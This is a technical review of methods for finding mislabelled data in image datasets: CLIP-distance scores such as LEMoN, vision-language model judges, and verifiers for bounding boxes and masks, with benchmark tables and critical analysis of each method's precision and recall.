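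For an image *x* with text *y*, the score is

s = d(*x*, *y*) + β s_image + γ s_text

where β and γ set the weight of the two neighbour terms. The image term takes the *k* images nearest to *x* and averages the distance between their texts and *y*:

s_image = (1/*k*) Σ d(*y*, *y_j*) × exp(−τ₁ d(*x*, *x_j*)) × exp(−τ₂ d(*x_j*, *y_j*))

The text term takes the *k* texts nearest to *y* and averages the distance between their images and *x*:

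s_text = (1/*k*) Σ d(*x*, *x_j*) × exp(−τ₁ d(*y*, *y_j*)) × exp(−τ₂ d(*x_j*, *y_j*))

Each term has its own τ₁ and τ₂. The τ₁ factor reduces the influence of neighbours that aren't very similar, which matters when *k* is too large. The τ₂ factor does the same for neighbours that are probably mislabelled themselves. With τ₂ = 5, a neighbour whose own image and text are 0.7 apart gets a factor of 0.030, and one whose image and text are 0.8 apart gets 0.018, so the first counts about 1.6 times as much. These factors also shrink the neighbour terms considerably, so a β of 5 gives those terms less weight than it appears to.

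For class labels, the distance between two texts in the image term is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ. (The paper prints this condition the other way round, evidently by mistake.) The image term is therefore a weighted share of similar images that have a different label. In the text term, all examples with the same label are equally near, so this term compares the image with others in its class. This should help with badly named classes, since a horse looks like the other images labelled "sorrel" regardless of how CLIP embeds the word.

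Two older detectors are special cases of this method. With β and γ set to 0, it uses only the CLIP distance. With a very large β and the other settings at 0, it becomes deep *k*-NN, which flags images whose neighbours mostly have other labels.

The method has two versions. In the tuned version, the settings are chosen on a validation set in which the errors are known, and 100 to 500 validation examples were enough in the caption experiments. The fixed version uses *k* = 30, β = γ = 5, τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 5 for every dataset.

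### What the theory shows

The main theorem concerns the text term without its exponential factors. Two texts are paraphrases if they describe the same thing. Let ζ be the share of an example's *k* nearest texts that paraphrase its own, and let *p* be the share of neighbours that are mislabelled. The theorem assumes that the distance between two images is normally distributed, with mean μ_same if the images have the same meaning and mean μ_diff otherwise.

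If an example is correctly labelled, a share ζ(1 − *p*) of its neighbours have images with the same meaning. If it is mislabelled, none do. On average, the scores of wrong and right labels therefore differ by

gap = E[ζ] (1 − *p*) (μ_diff − μ_same)

where E[ζ] is the average of ζ. The AUC is then Φ(gap / σ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and

σ² = (E[ζ](1 − *p*) σ_same² + (2 − E[ζ](1 − *p*)) σ_diff²) / *k* + Var(ζ) (1 − *p*)² (μ_diff − μ_same)²

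The AUC is above 50% if three conditions hold: some neighbours are paraphrases, not all neighbours are mislabelled, and images with the same meaning are closer together on average. These conditions are mild, but the result is also weak, since an AUC of 50% is no better than chance. By symmetry, the same argument applies to the image term.

The formula can also greatly overestimate the AUC. Suppose *k* = 30, every neighbour is a paraphrase and 40% of the neighbours are mislabelled. If both kinds of distance have standard deviation *s* and their means differ by *s*, the gap is 0.6*s* and σ is 0.26*s*, which gives an AUC of 99%. On the version of CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors, the text term alone had an AUC of only 80%.

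One likely reason is that the theorem treats the distances from an image to its neighbours as independent. An unusual photograph is far from all of them, so averaging over 30 neighbours removes less of the variation than the formula implies. The theorem also assumes that a mislabelled image resembles none of its neighbours' images. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because a dog labelled "cat" then has other dogs labelled "cat" among its neighbours.

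The normal distributions look reasonable for CIFAR but less so for captions. In a test on 20 captions, the distances to paraphrases were consistent with a normal distribution for only 8.

A second theorem supports the plain CLIP distance, but only weakly. It treats the label as a number with random noise added and shows that the noise is unlikely to make the distance much smaller, whereas a useful detector needs the noise to make it larger. The theorem also assumes that small changes in the label cause small changes in the embedding, which limits how much larger the distance can become.

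### LEMoN's detection results

*LEMoN* compares the method with twelve others on eight datasets, four with class labels and four with captions. It computes all the CLIP scores with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model, except on chest X-rays, where it uses BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text.

The table gives the AUC, in percent, for detecting errors in class labels. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain human errors, and miniImageNet and Stanford Cars contain errors from the web. One row uses planted errors that depend on the class. AUM (the margin averaged over training) and confident learning both require training a classifier.

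| Dataset | AUM | Confident learning | Deep *k*-NN | CLIP distance | CLIP probability | LEMoN, fixed | LEMoN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 98.3 | 89.6 | 97.8 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100N | 92.3 | 78.6 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 84.9 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 82.4 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 95.1 | 96.6 | 94.9 | 96.7 |
| miniImageNet | 83.1 | 59.5 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
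| Stanford Cars | 70.4 | 60.7 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

The comparison is unfair to confident learning because the method only produced a yes or no for each example. It scored much higher on CIFAR-10N when Li and colleagues ranked examples by its probabilities.

The advantage of outside knowledge is clearest in the row with class-dependent errors. When 40% of the labels are wrong and the mislabelled images in a class all get the same wrong label, an image's neighbours support that label, and deep *k*-NN does little better than chance. CLIP was not trained on these labels, so its performance does not drop. On the human errors, AUM does slightly better than LEMoN, as CLIP is less suited to the low-resolution CIFAR images.

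Comparing examples with their neighbours helped a lot on CIFAR but hardly at all on miniImageNet. On CIFAR-10N, the image term alone had an AUC of 98.1%, the same as the full method. A project with class labels could therefore get most of the benefit from this much simpler score.

For captions, the experiments planted errors in 40% of the examples by swapping texts between similar ones, such as photographs with the same kind of object. The comparison includes three other ways to use a VLM. LLaVA (v1.6, 13 billion parameters) acted as a simple judge. VDC used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write questions about each caption, had InstructBLIP answer them from the image, and then had the language model evaluate the answers. CapFilt is a BLIP model trained to recognise good captions in MS COCO, so it has an unfair advantage on that dataset. The AUCs, again in percent, were:

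| Dataset | LLaVA | VDC | CapFilt | CLIP distance | LEMoN, fixed | LEMoN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (photographs) | 79.3 | 92.9 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| MS COCO (photographs) | 80.3 | 94.1 | 99.3 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| MM-IMDb (film posters and plots) | 58.4 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays and reports) | 53.9 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 70.4 |

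The plain CLIP distance is a strong baseline. LEMoN with fixed settings did worse than it on three of the four datasets, and tuned LEMoN did only one or two points better on MS COCO and MM-IMDb. Captions seldom repeat exactly, so even a correct caption can differ a lot from its neighbours' captions. Errors were much easier to catch when captions were swapped at random, and the CLIP distance alone then had an AUC of 99.5% on MS COCO.

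The X-ray results are poor for every method. The best F1 was 61%, while flagging every example would have given 57% at this error rate. Changing the encoder helped far more than adding neighbour terms. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the X-ray dataset, including the wrong reports, raised the AUC of the plain distance from 64% to 77%. CheXzero, trained on the correct reports, raised it to 88%, and LEMoN's neighbour terms then added almost nothing.

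A high AUC can still mean low precision when errors are rare. In a test on the original labels and captions, with no planted errors, a person checked the 200 most suspicious examples from each dataset without knowing which method had picked them. Precision was 10% for LEMoN and 5.5% for the plain CLIP distance on CIFAR-10, 20.5% and 11% on CIFAR-100, 25.5% and 19.5% on MS COCO, and 41% and 32.5% on Flickr30k. Using neighbours therefore nearly doubled the number of real errors found on CIFAR, but most of the flagged examples in every dataset were not errors. Filtering with LEMoN also improved captioning models trained on the data with planted errors.

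LEMoN scored lower in a later comparison. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tested it using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and reported F1 scores from 31% to 76% across datasets and noise levels. In the original paper, the tuned version scored 51% to 92% on the four class-label datasets. The encoder and the error rates may account for part of the difference. *Towards Cross-Modal Error Detection with Tables and Images* (2025) notes that choosing LEMoN's settings involves assumptions about the type and amount of noise, which users seldom know in advance.

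### Asking a VLM judge

*LEMoN* asks LLaVA whether an image's proposed caption is correct, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers. It computes a score from the probability that LLaVA assigns to the first word of its answer. A confident "No" gives a high score and a confident "Yes" a low one, so the results can be ranked like CLIP distances.

A VLM can also classify the image itself and flag any disagreement with the given label, but this produces far too many false alarms. *MISF* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with BLIP on satellite photographs and pet breeds. With 20% planted errors, BLIP caught 94.5% to 99% of the wrong labels but also flagged half of the correct ones, which implies a precision of about one third. These figures are only a rough guide, because confident learning flagged right and wrong labels at nearly equal rates in the same experiments, which conflicts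 with the other evidence and suggests a problem with the set-up.

Stronger models have the same difficulty. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from 625 ImageNet classes and had GPT-4o (August 2024 version) classify them. Among images with a single object class, 16,177 had a correct original label and 1,894 had a wrong one. GPT-4o named a different class for about 14% of the correctly labelled images, or roughly 2,250. Even if its answer also differed from every wrong label, fewer than half of the images flagged this way would be mislabelled.

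GPT-4o was more useful for suggesting corrections. When the original label was wrong, it named the right class for 38% of the images. EVA-02, a supervised classifier that was much better on the correctly labelled images, did so for only 27%, probably because it had learned from ImageNet's own labels. Where GPT-4o disagreed with the new human labels, annotators who took a second look adopted or added its answer in about half of the cases.

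### REVEAL: voting for every label in an image

Pang and colleagues built REVEAL to find *missing* labels, for objects that are in the image but not in the dataset's annotation, as well as wrong ones. It combines four VLMs: BLIP, LLaVA-13B, Janus-Pro-7B and Qwen-VL-Plus. BLIP scores the match between the image and each class name. The other three answer prompts, and Pang and colleagues considered three kinds:

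- a separate yes-or-no question about each class, which takes 100 prompts per image on CIFAR-100
- one prompt that lists all the classes and asks for every label that applies
- several prompts, each listing only some of the classes

Pang and colleagues limited the number of classes in each prompt because the models missed more labels as the lists grew longer. On the first 100 test images of CIFAR-100, Janus found 89% of the labels when each prompt listed 10 classes, 83% with 20 classes and 43% with all 100. With 20 classes per prompt, LLaVA took 5 minutes to process the 100 images, Qwen took 10 and Janus took 40. Asking for a description of the image and a reason for each choice improved the answers. They also shuffled the classes, since alphabetical order seemed to bias the models.

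The models still made characteristic mistakes. Janus answered "snake" when the list offered only specific kinds of snake. LLaVA gave "apple" for an oak tree because the surroundings looked like a place where apples grow. When none of the listed classes fitted, models often picked one anyway; for example, Qwen labelled a porcupine "reel". On CIFAR-10, Qwen also chose "bird" and "cat" much too often.

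REVEAL then combines the VLMs' answers with the original label and with suggestions from two label-cleaning tools. These are Cleanlab, the software for confident learning, and Docta, which compares each label with those of similar images. Docta took part only on the CIFAR datasets and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each method's weight depends on its answers for the first 100 images:

weight = (share of the reference labels found) × (1 − average number of labels given / number of classes)

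The second factor penalises methods that name too many classes. The reference labels come from a vote among the methods, with a manual check. A label's support is the sum of the weights of the methods that chose it. REVEAL keeps the labels whose support reaches a threshold, up to a maximum number per image, and converts their support into probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, the weights are 0.975 for the original label, 0.973 for Docta, 0.928 for Cleanlab and between 0.650 and 0.815 for the VLMs. Suppose an image is labelled "cat" and all six other methods answer only "dog". The support is 4.819 for "dog" and 0.975 for "cat". Both exceed the threshold of 0.900, so REVEAL keeps both labels, with probabilities of 98% for "dog" and 2% for "cat".

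On all six datasets, the original label's own vote is enough to reach the threshold, so the label can drop out only if enough other labels have more support. The number of wrong labels therefore depends on whether a label that merely loses first place counts as wrong. On ImageNet, Caltech-256 and QuickDraw (a set of sketches), a single vote from any method is enough to reach the threshold, which makes it easy to report missing labels.

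| Test set | Images | Wrong labels | Images with missing labels | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 38 (0.4%) | 1,325 (13%) | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 552 (5.5%) | 6,083 (61%) | 88.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 30,607 | 766 (2.5%) | 30,187 (99%) | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 6,546 (13%) | 35,147 (70%) | 56.9% |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 462 (18%) | 2,500 (100%) | 63.0% |
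| MNIST | 10,000 | 24 (0.2%) | 469 (5%) | 77.6% |

REVEAL's counts of wrong labels are plausible. Crowd workers in the study by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller confirmed 54 errors in CIFAR-10 and 585 in CIFAR-100, and Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. REVEAL's totals are similar, but it may have found errors in different images.

The counts of missing labels are much too high. Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in only a third of ImageNet's images, less than half the share that REVEAL reports. Each MNIST image shows a single digit, so a "missing" label there can only reflect doubt about which digit it is, such as a 4 or a 9. On larger class lists, the extra labels may also be near-synonyms or words with two meanings, such as "bat" and "baseball bat".

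REVEAL uses human judgement in the original labels and the manual check of the reference images. It used the crowd workers' votes only for comparison, and the workers voted only on images that Cleanlab had already flagged. The measure of agreement is also lenient. When the workers chose the original label, REVEAL counted as agreeing if its list included that label, so longer lists usually scored better. On ImageNet, BLIP alone agreed with the workers more often than REVEAL did (66% against 57%).

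### Judges from 2026

More recent studies use better models and ask them narrower questions. Guo showed two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, one image at a time with a short list of classes and a dictionary definition of each. The list contained the given label, any equivalent class and up to four alternatives proposed by image classifiers, in random order. A judge could answer that the label was correct, that it was wrong, that no ImageNet class was present, or that the image was unclear. In the prompt, Guo warned the judges about similar classes and told them to accept a label if any clearly visible object belonged to that class.

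Flags from both judges together had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.68 on images whose labels a set of existing classifiers had failed to predict, compared with 0.68 and 0.47 on random images. The judges' false positive rate was also higher on these images, at roughly 11% compared with 3%, but precision still rose because half of the images were mislabelled.

Requiring both judges to agree raised precision but lowered recall. On images that eight classifiers had all misclassified, each judge alone had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of about 0.74, compared with 0.83 and 0.66 when both had to agree. The two judges are far from independent, so adding the second removes only some of the false alarms.

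Guo shows the judges which classes are under consideration, but hiding the alternatives that classifiers proposed made little difference. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) hides the stored label as well. Three VLMs answer yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether it contains a purple drape, and may reply "uncertain". If a majority contradicts a stored answer, the method reports a label disagreement. An earlier version of the group of VLMs included Gemini 3.5 Flash.

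The final committee sorted 35 of 37 wrong labels into this group, a recall of 95%. This result may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from the 100 examples used to calibrate the committee, all of which another model had failed. The committee also rejected or set aside 15 of the 45 examples in which the stored answers were right and the model was wrong.

Hiding the label prevents a judge from simply agreeing with it. This works well for yes-or-no questions, where the possible answers are obvious. With a thousand classes, a judge without the label has to classify the image, which brings back the false alarms from near-synonyms and secondary objects.

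### Cost, calibration and wording

Similarity scores are far faster to compute. On MS COCO, *LEMoN* reports about 12 milliseconds per example for the CLIP distance, 19 for LEMoN and 4,460 for VDC, which uses a series of questions. At those speeds, a million captions would take about 3 hours, 5 hours and 52 days on one graphics card. A judge that answers a single question is faster than VDC, but it still has to run a large model on every image.

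None of these methods requires training on the suspect dataset, but the X-ray results show that training can be worth the effort for specialised images. Chen and colleagues adapted a detector in another way, using ChatGPT to write image descriptions for each class and Stable Diffusion v1-4 to turn them into 500 pictures per class. They trained an ordinary classifier on these pictures and a small set of checked examples, then repeatedly added examples whose labels matched the classifier's confident predictions to the training data. On satellite photographs with 20% random label errors, the classifier caught 99% of the wrong labels and flagged 7% of the correct ones.

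A CLIP distance has no natural cut-off, so the user needs either a few hundred checked examples to choose a threshold or a fixed number of examples to review. A judge gives a definite answer without a threshold, but this leaves only a few ways to trade precision against recall, such as changing how many judges must agree. If the model provides the probability of "Yes" or "No", the user can adjust this trade-off more finely, though LLaVA's probabilities ranked captions less well than CLIP distances did.

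CLIP is sensitive mainly to the class name. Judges can also use a definition, which helps with names like "sorrel", but their answers depend on the rest of the prompt. Kisel and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision, a 72-billion-parameter model, was 71% accurate on the corrected labels when it described images freely and its description was matched to the nearest class name. Accuracy fell to 53% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 classes. GPT-4o was slightly better with the list. The order of the images and the number in each request also affected accuracy.

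The prompt's wording can change what counts as an error. One of the prompts that Pang and colleagues considered asks whether the class is "the main object of this image". A judge that follows it should reject "computer mouse" if the keyboard is more prominent, while Guo's prompt accepts any clearly visible object. The prompt therefore has to state the labelling rules that the annotators followed, including how to treat secondary objects and overlapping classes. Volkov and colleagues had to revise many of ImageNet's class names and definitions before people could label the images consistently, and a judge probably needs the same revisions.

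For a large dataset, it makes sense to rank all the examples with a score that takes little compute and send only the most suspicious ones to a judge. This saves money and should raise the judge's precision, because errors are more common among those examples. The disadvantage is that both steps miss errors. If the examples sent to the judge include 80% of the errors and the judge recognises 68% of those, the combination finds only 54%. The same two steps could also be used for object detection, where *AutoVDC* (2025) uses VLMs to check annotations.

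## Checking bounding boxes and masks

Image classification datasets record what a photograph shows. Object detection datasets also record where each object is, usually with a bounding box, which is a rectangle drawn around the object and given a class label. Segmentation datasets use masks, which mark the individual pixels of an object or region.

Labels that include location can be wrong in more ways than class labels alone. A box can have the right class but sit too far to one side or include too much background. An object can also have no box, or a box can surround nothing of interest. A CLIP distance or a VLM judge can only be used to check an existing label, so for missing boxes, another method must first suggest where the unlabelled object is.

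To decide whether two boxes mark the same object, most methods use the *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a box is shifted sideways by a fraction *s* of its width, its IoU with the original is (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*). A shift of 10% gives 0.82, and a shift of a third gives 0.5. Someone therefore has to choose the IoU below which a shifted box counts as an error.

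### AutoVDC's two stages

*AutoVDC*, by researchers at Mercedes-Benz, begins with an object detector, which is a model that finds objects in an image and predicts a box and a class for each. ("Detector" on its own still means a method for finding label errors.) The object detector is a network called DETR. AutoVDC matches its predictions to the given boxes at an IoU of at least 0.65 and treats three kinds of disagreement as possible errors:

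- The boxes match, but the classes differ.
- A given box has no matching prediction. Either the box is wrong or DETR missed the object.
- DETR confidently predicts an object where there is no given box. Either the label is missing or DETR is mistaken.

A badly shifted box can cause the second and third kinds at once. A smaller shift goes undetected, because a box of the right size can be off to one side by up to 21% of its width and still match.

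In the second stage, a VLM judges each disagreement. AutoVDC crops the image around the box, draws the box in green and asks the VLM whether the box contains the named class and, if so, whether it fits the object "well enough". A "no" for an annotated box means a label error, as does a "yes" for a box that only DETR predicted, because the object should have had a label.

### What the judge gains and loses

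The main test used KITTI, a set of street scenes photographed from a car. The researchers removed heavily hidden objects and planted errors in about 30% of the test annotations, divided evenly among shifted boxes, wrong classes, missing boxes and extra boxes. They had trained DETR on clean labels, so its proposals were unusually good. They used the VLM "zero-shot", meaning it had no training for this task.

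| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR's proposals, no judge | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| With DeepSeek-VL2, zero-shot | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| With Gemini 2.0 Flash, zero-shot | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| With GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| With Llama 3.2 Vision, zero-shot | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| With Llama, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| With Llama, fine-tuned to give reasons | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

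Adding GPT-4.1 leaves F1 about the same, but it produces fewer false alarms and misses more real errors. In a set of 1,000 annotations with 300 errors, DETR alone would flag about 400, of which 288 would be real errors and 112 false alarms. GPT-4.1 would remove about 66 of the false alarms but also reject 48 of the real errors. If people review every flag anyway, GPT-4.1 saves them 114 checks but loses those 48 errors, which may not be worthwhile. Using it makes more sense if software acts on the flags without review.

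The fine-tuned Llama removes about 94 of the 112 false alarms and loses only 12 real errors. The researchers trained this 11-billion-parameter model on separate KITTI images in which half the annotations had planted errors. In the better version, the training answers included a short reason, for example that the class was right but the box needed shifting. The paper calls adding these reasons essential, but fine-tuning without them had already raised F1 from 0.60 to 0.89.

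Fine-tuning probably helps so much partly because "well enough" has no fixed meaning, and the training examples define the threshold. The test also somewhat favors the fine-tuned model, because it was trained on the same kinds of planted errors that it then had to find.

### Recall by type of error

The next table gives the judge's recall for each type of error, counting only errors that DETR had passed on.

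| VLM | Wrong class | Superfluous box | Missing box | Shifted box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Llama, fine-tuned to give reasons | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

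GPT-4.1 recognises nearly every wrong class and superfluous box but misses about two in five shifted boxes. DeepSeek-VL2 misses nearly all the shifted boxes. Its scores probably reflect a tendency to answer "yes", although *AutoVDC* describes it as an expert on missing boxes. "Yes" is correct when DETR has found an unlabelled car, but wrong when a given box covers only part of a car. The untrained Llama shows the same pattern less strongly.

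nuImages, a larger driving dataset with more than 800,000 boxes, provided a harder test. The researchers planted errors in about 15% of the annotations, trained DETR on labels that were equally bad and kept the difficult objects. Only 19% of DETR's proposals were real errors. The fine-tuned Llama raised precision to 0.78, while recall fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Without fine-tuning, Llama managed a precision of only 0.30 and a recall of 0.44.

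The first stage saved less work here than the paper suggests. At this error rate, a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.86 mean that DETR flagged about two thirds of the dataset, and the judge had to check everything it flagged.

The zero-shot results come from old models. The researchers accessed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025, and DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 date from 2024. The researchers expect VLMs to need less fine-tuning as their spatial reasoning improves. That is plausible, but the evidence from newer models is indirect.

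*Attend to Evidence* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to validate boxes around the parts of an image needed to answer a question. The boxes came from Qwen3.5-27B and from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a text description of what to find. Validation cost about $30, and an audit of the whole pipeline's output found that 95.3% of the boxes were valid. The audit didn't measure how many bad boxes Gemini caught. A box also only had to contain relevant evidence to count as valid, which is an easier standard to meet than fitting tightly. The pipeline even merged the two models' boxes into a larger one when they overlapped closely.

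A VLM can also propose a box of its own. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) re-checked items on which VLMs had drawn boxes. In about a third of the cases where a VLM seemed to have boxed the wrong object, the annotation was faulty.

### Models trained to grade boxes and masks

The main alternative to a general-purpose judge is a model trained only to grade annotations. *ClipGrader* (Lu, Bian and Shah, 2025) fine-tunes the largest version of CLIP to do this. The method draws the box on the image in magenta, crops a square around it and compares the crop with a list of sentences. The list has two sentences for each class, one describing a good box and one a bad box, plus a single sentence for a box that contains only background. COCO, the photograph collection that *LEMoN* used for captions, also has boxes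 in 80 classes, so its list has 161 sentences.

Lu and colleagues trained ClipGrader using COCO's own boxes as good examples. They made bad examples by moving and resizing these boxes until their IoU with the originals was between 0.5 and 0.8, and background examples by placing random boxes away from labelled objects. ClipGrader chose the right sentence for 91% of the test boxes. At the threshold they report, it accepted 1.8% of the bad boxes and rejected 15.3% of the good ones. At those rates, if 5% of a dataset's boxes were bad, about a quarter of the boxes it flagged would actually be bad.

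ClipGrader needs relatively little training data. Trained on a tenth of COCO, it still accepted only 2.1% of the bad boxes, although it rejected 27% of the good ones. However, it needs examples of every class. Its accuracy was about 11% on more than 1,100 classes that weren't in its training data, partly because it misclassified many of the objects as background. It also can't find missing boxes, since it only grades existing ones.

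Fine-tuning the image encoder alone worked about as well as fine-tuning all of CLIP, but fine-tuning only the text encoder left accuracy at around 30%. More detailed descriptions of good and bad boxes didn't help either. If the same holds for larger VLMs, improving the prompt's wording won't make them much better at detecting shifted boxes.

The annotation tool in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* has a similar verifier, which trains on boxes that annotators have already accepted. Its bad examples are boxes moved to an IoU of 0.4 or less and boxes with a random wrong class. The verifier assesses each box 30 times with random variation in its weights. The tool sends a box back to a person if the average risk is high or the 30 results vary widely.

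In the later rounds of a small test on phone screenshots, the riskiest 1% of boxes contained 3.2 to 3.7 times as many errors as a random sample. For the riskiest 10%, the ratio was 2.4 by the last round. Precision also depends on the overall error rate. If 5% of all boxes are wrong, a ratio of three means a precision of 15%, and if 20% are wrong, it means 60%.

Meta used trained verifiers on a much larger scale for *SAM 3* (2025), a model that segments every object matching a short phrase. People first accepted or rejected proposed masks and checked whether each image had a mask for every matching object. Meta then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on these decisions to do both checks. The verifiers learned from a segmentation model's real mistakes rather than planted ones. People corrected the masks in images that failed the completeness check.

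According to the paper, the verifiers matched or surpassed human accuracy and roughly doubled the speed of annotation. On new kinds of images, the mask-quality check worked without further training, but the completeness check needed some new human labels. Noticing missing masks therefore seems to depend more on the type of image than judging existing masks does.

### Learning from planted errors

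Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a network to find errors in both boxes and masks. In each dataset, they deleted annotations, changed their classes or added spurious ones, with a probability of up to 20% per object. They didn't shift any boxes. The network learns to outline these planted errors from the photograph, the altered annotations and the predictions of an ordinary model for the same task. For most datasets, it also receives an image of the differences between the annotations and the predictions.

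The table compares planted errors in test data with errors that were already in the datasets. For the last four datasets, the precision on real errors comes from a manual check of flags on 200 images, with a stricter threshold than in the planted-error test.

| Dataset | Annotations | Precision, planted | Recall, planted | Precision, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | masks | 40% | 96% | 7% |
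| ADE20K (varied scenes) | masks | 35% | 82% | 6% |
| LIVECell (microscope images) | masks | 87% | 73% | 30% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | boxes | 42% | 85% | 19% |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | boxes | 51% | 76% | 41% |

Precision was lower on real errors than on planted ones in every dataset. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since real errors are rarer. But the method's lead on masks over its main competitor, an older method based on the uncertainty of a segmentation network, also shrank. On planted errors in Cityscapes, the new method had a recall of 96%, compared with 33% for the older one. On real errors, recall was 70% for the new method and 60% for the older one, and their precision was almost the same.

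The list of real errors in Cityscapes has 459 entries. Reviewers found 228 by checking the older method's proposals and the other 231 by checking the new method's. Errors that neither method proposed aren't on the list, so both recall figures are probably too high. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be real errors that nobody has confirmed.

Removing the photograph from the network's input slightly improved its results. The network apparently learned to compare annotations with predictions and hardly used the photograph. If the ordinary model's predictions repeat an annotation error, the network is unlikely to detect it.

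### How many real errors the methods find

To measure recall properly, someone has to search the images without relying on a detector's proposals. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) did this for pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. Several annotators marked every person they could find, and others then answered short questions about each box, such as whether it showed a real human. Each box received 48 answers on average.

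The original labels had 330 errors among people at least 25 pixels tall whom the annotators clearly identified as pedestrians. Of these, 218 were missing boxes and 112 were badly placed boxes, with an IoU below 0.5. For comparison, the original labels for these images contain 896 pedestrians.

Penquitt and colleagues then tested two object detectors, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, together with methods that rank the detectors' predictions by how likely each is to reveal a label error. Even at the lowest confidence threshold, YOLOX's predictions covered only 186 of the 330 errors and Cascade R-CNN's covered 260, so the methods missed at least 44% and 21% of the errors, respectively. Under looser criteria that included very small pedestrians, up to 66% went undetected. A better judge can't recover these errors because it never receives them, and AutoVDC's first stage imposes the same kind of limit.

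Most of the methods still found 150 to 200 errors with no more human effort than the least laborious way of annotating from scratch. But the quality of the review mattered. When 11 people were asked only whether the object was a pedestrian, their answers introduced several hundred new errors. The lower-quality strategies added more errors than they removed.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, September 2026), by much of the same team, covers more classes and datasets. Crowd workers re-annotated KITTI, Pascal VOC, COCO's validation images and most of Cityscapes, and the researchers then counted errors in the original labels in two ways. The lenient count includes any object whose class has a probability of at least 50%, based on the annotators' answers. The strict count requires a probability of at least 80% and a height of at least 40 pixels. Neither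 count includes superfluous boxes.

| Dataset | Missing, lenient | Badly placed, lenient | Wrong class, lenient | Missing, strict | Badly placed, strict | Wrong class, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 | 2,229 | 1,318 | 56 |
| COCO | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 | 2,685 | 3,497 | 98 |
| KITTI | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 | 961 | 2,174 | 479 |
| Pascal VOC | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 | 761 | 1,290 | 25 |

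Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main problem in all four datasets, but this holds only for the lenient count. In the strict count, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Wrong class labels are comparatively rare in both counts.

This matters for the AutoVDC results because a quarter of the planted errors were wrong classes and another quarter were superfluous boxes, the two types that zero-shot judges handle best. Weighting recall by the strict KITTI counts lowers GPT-4.1's from 0.84 to about 0.69, but the fine-tuned Llama's only from 0.96 to 0.92. The calculation assumes real misplacements are as easy to recognise as planted ones, which may be optimistic.

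The 2026 study also used its corrected annotations to compare detectors of label errors. The best was a very simple one. It takes the predictions of Grounding DINO that match no given label and sorts them by confidence. At the most favourable threshold, its results were:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57% | 62% | 59% |
| Pascal VOC | 37% | 54% | 44% |
| COCO | 38% | 51% | 44% |
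| Cityscapes | 28% | 44% | 34% |

Three methods designed to find label errors, including Cleanlab's ObjectLab, had F1 scores between 10% and 37%, even though a flag needed an IoU of only 0.1 with a real error to count as correct.

When the benchmark accepted all of Grounding DINO's predictions, even the least likely, they covered at least 98% of the errors. But at most 2% of the unmatched predictions pointed to an error, which implies about 1.7 million boxes to check on KITTI. The main problem with such an object detector is sorting its proposals. A VLM judge could do this, but the benchmark didn't include one.

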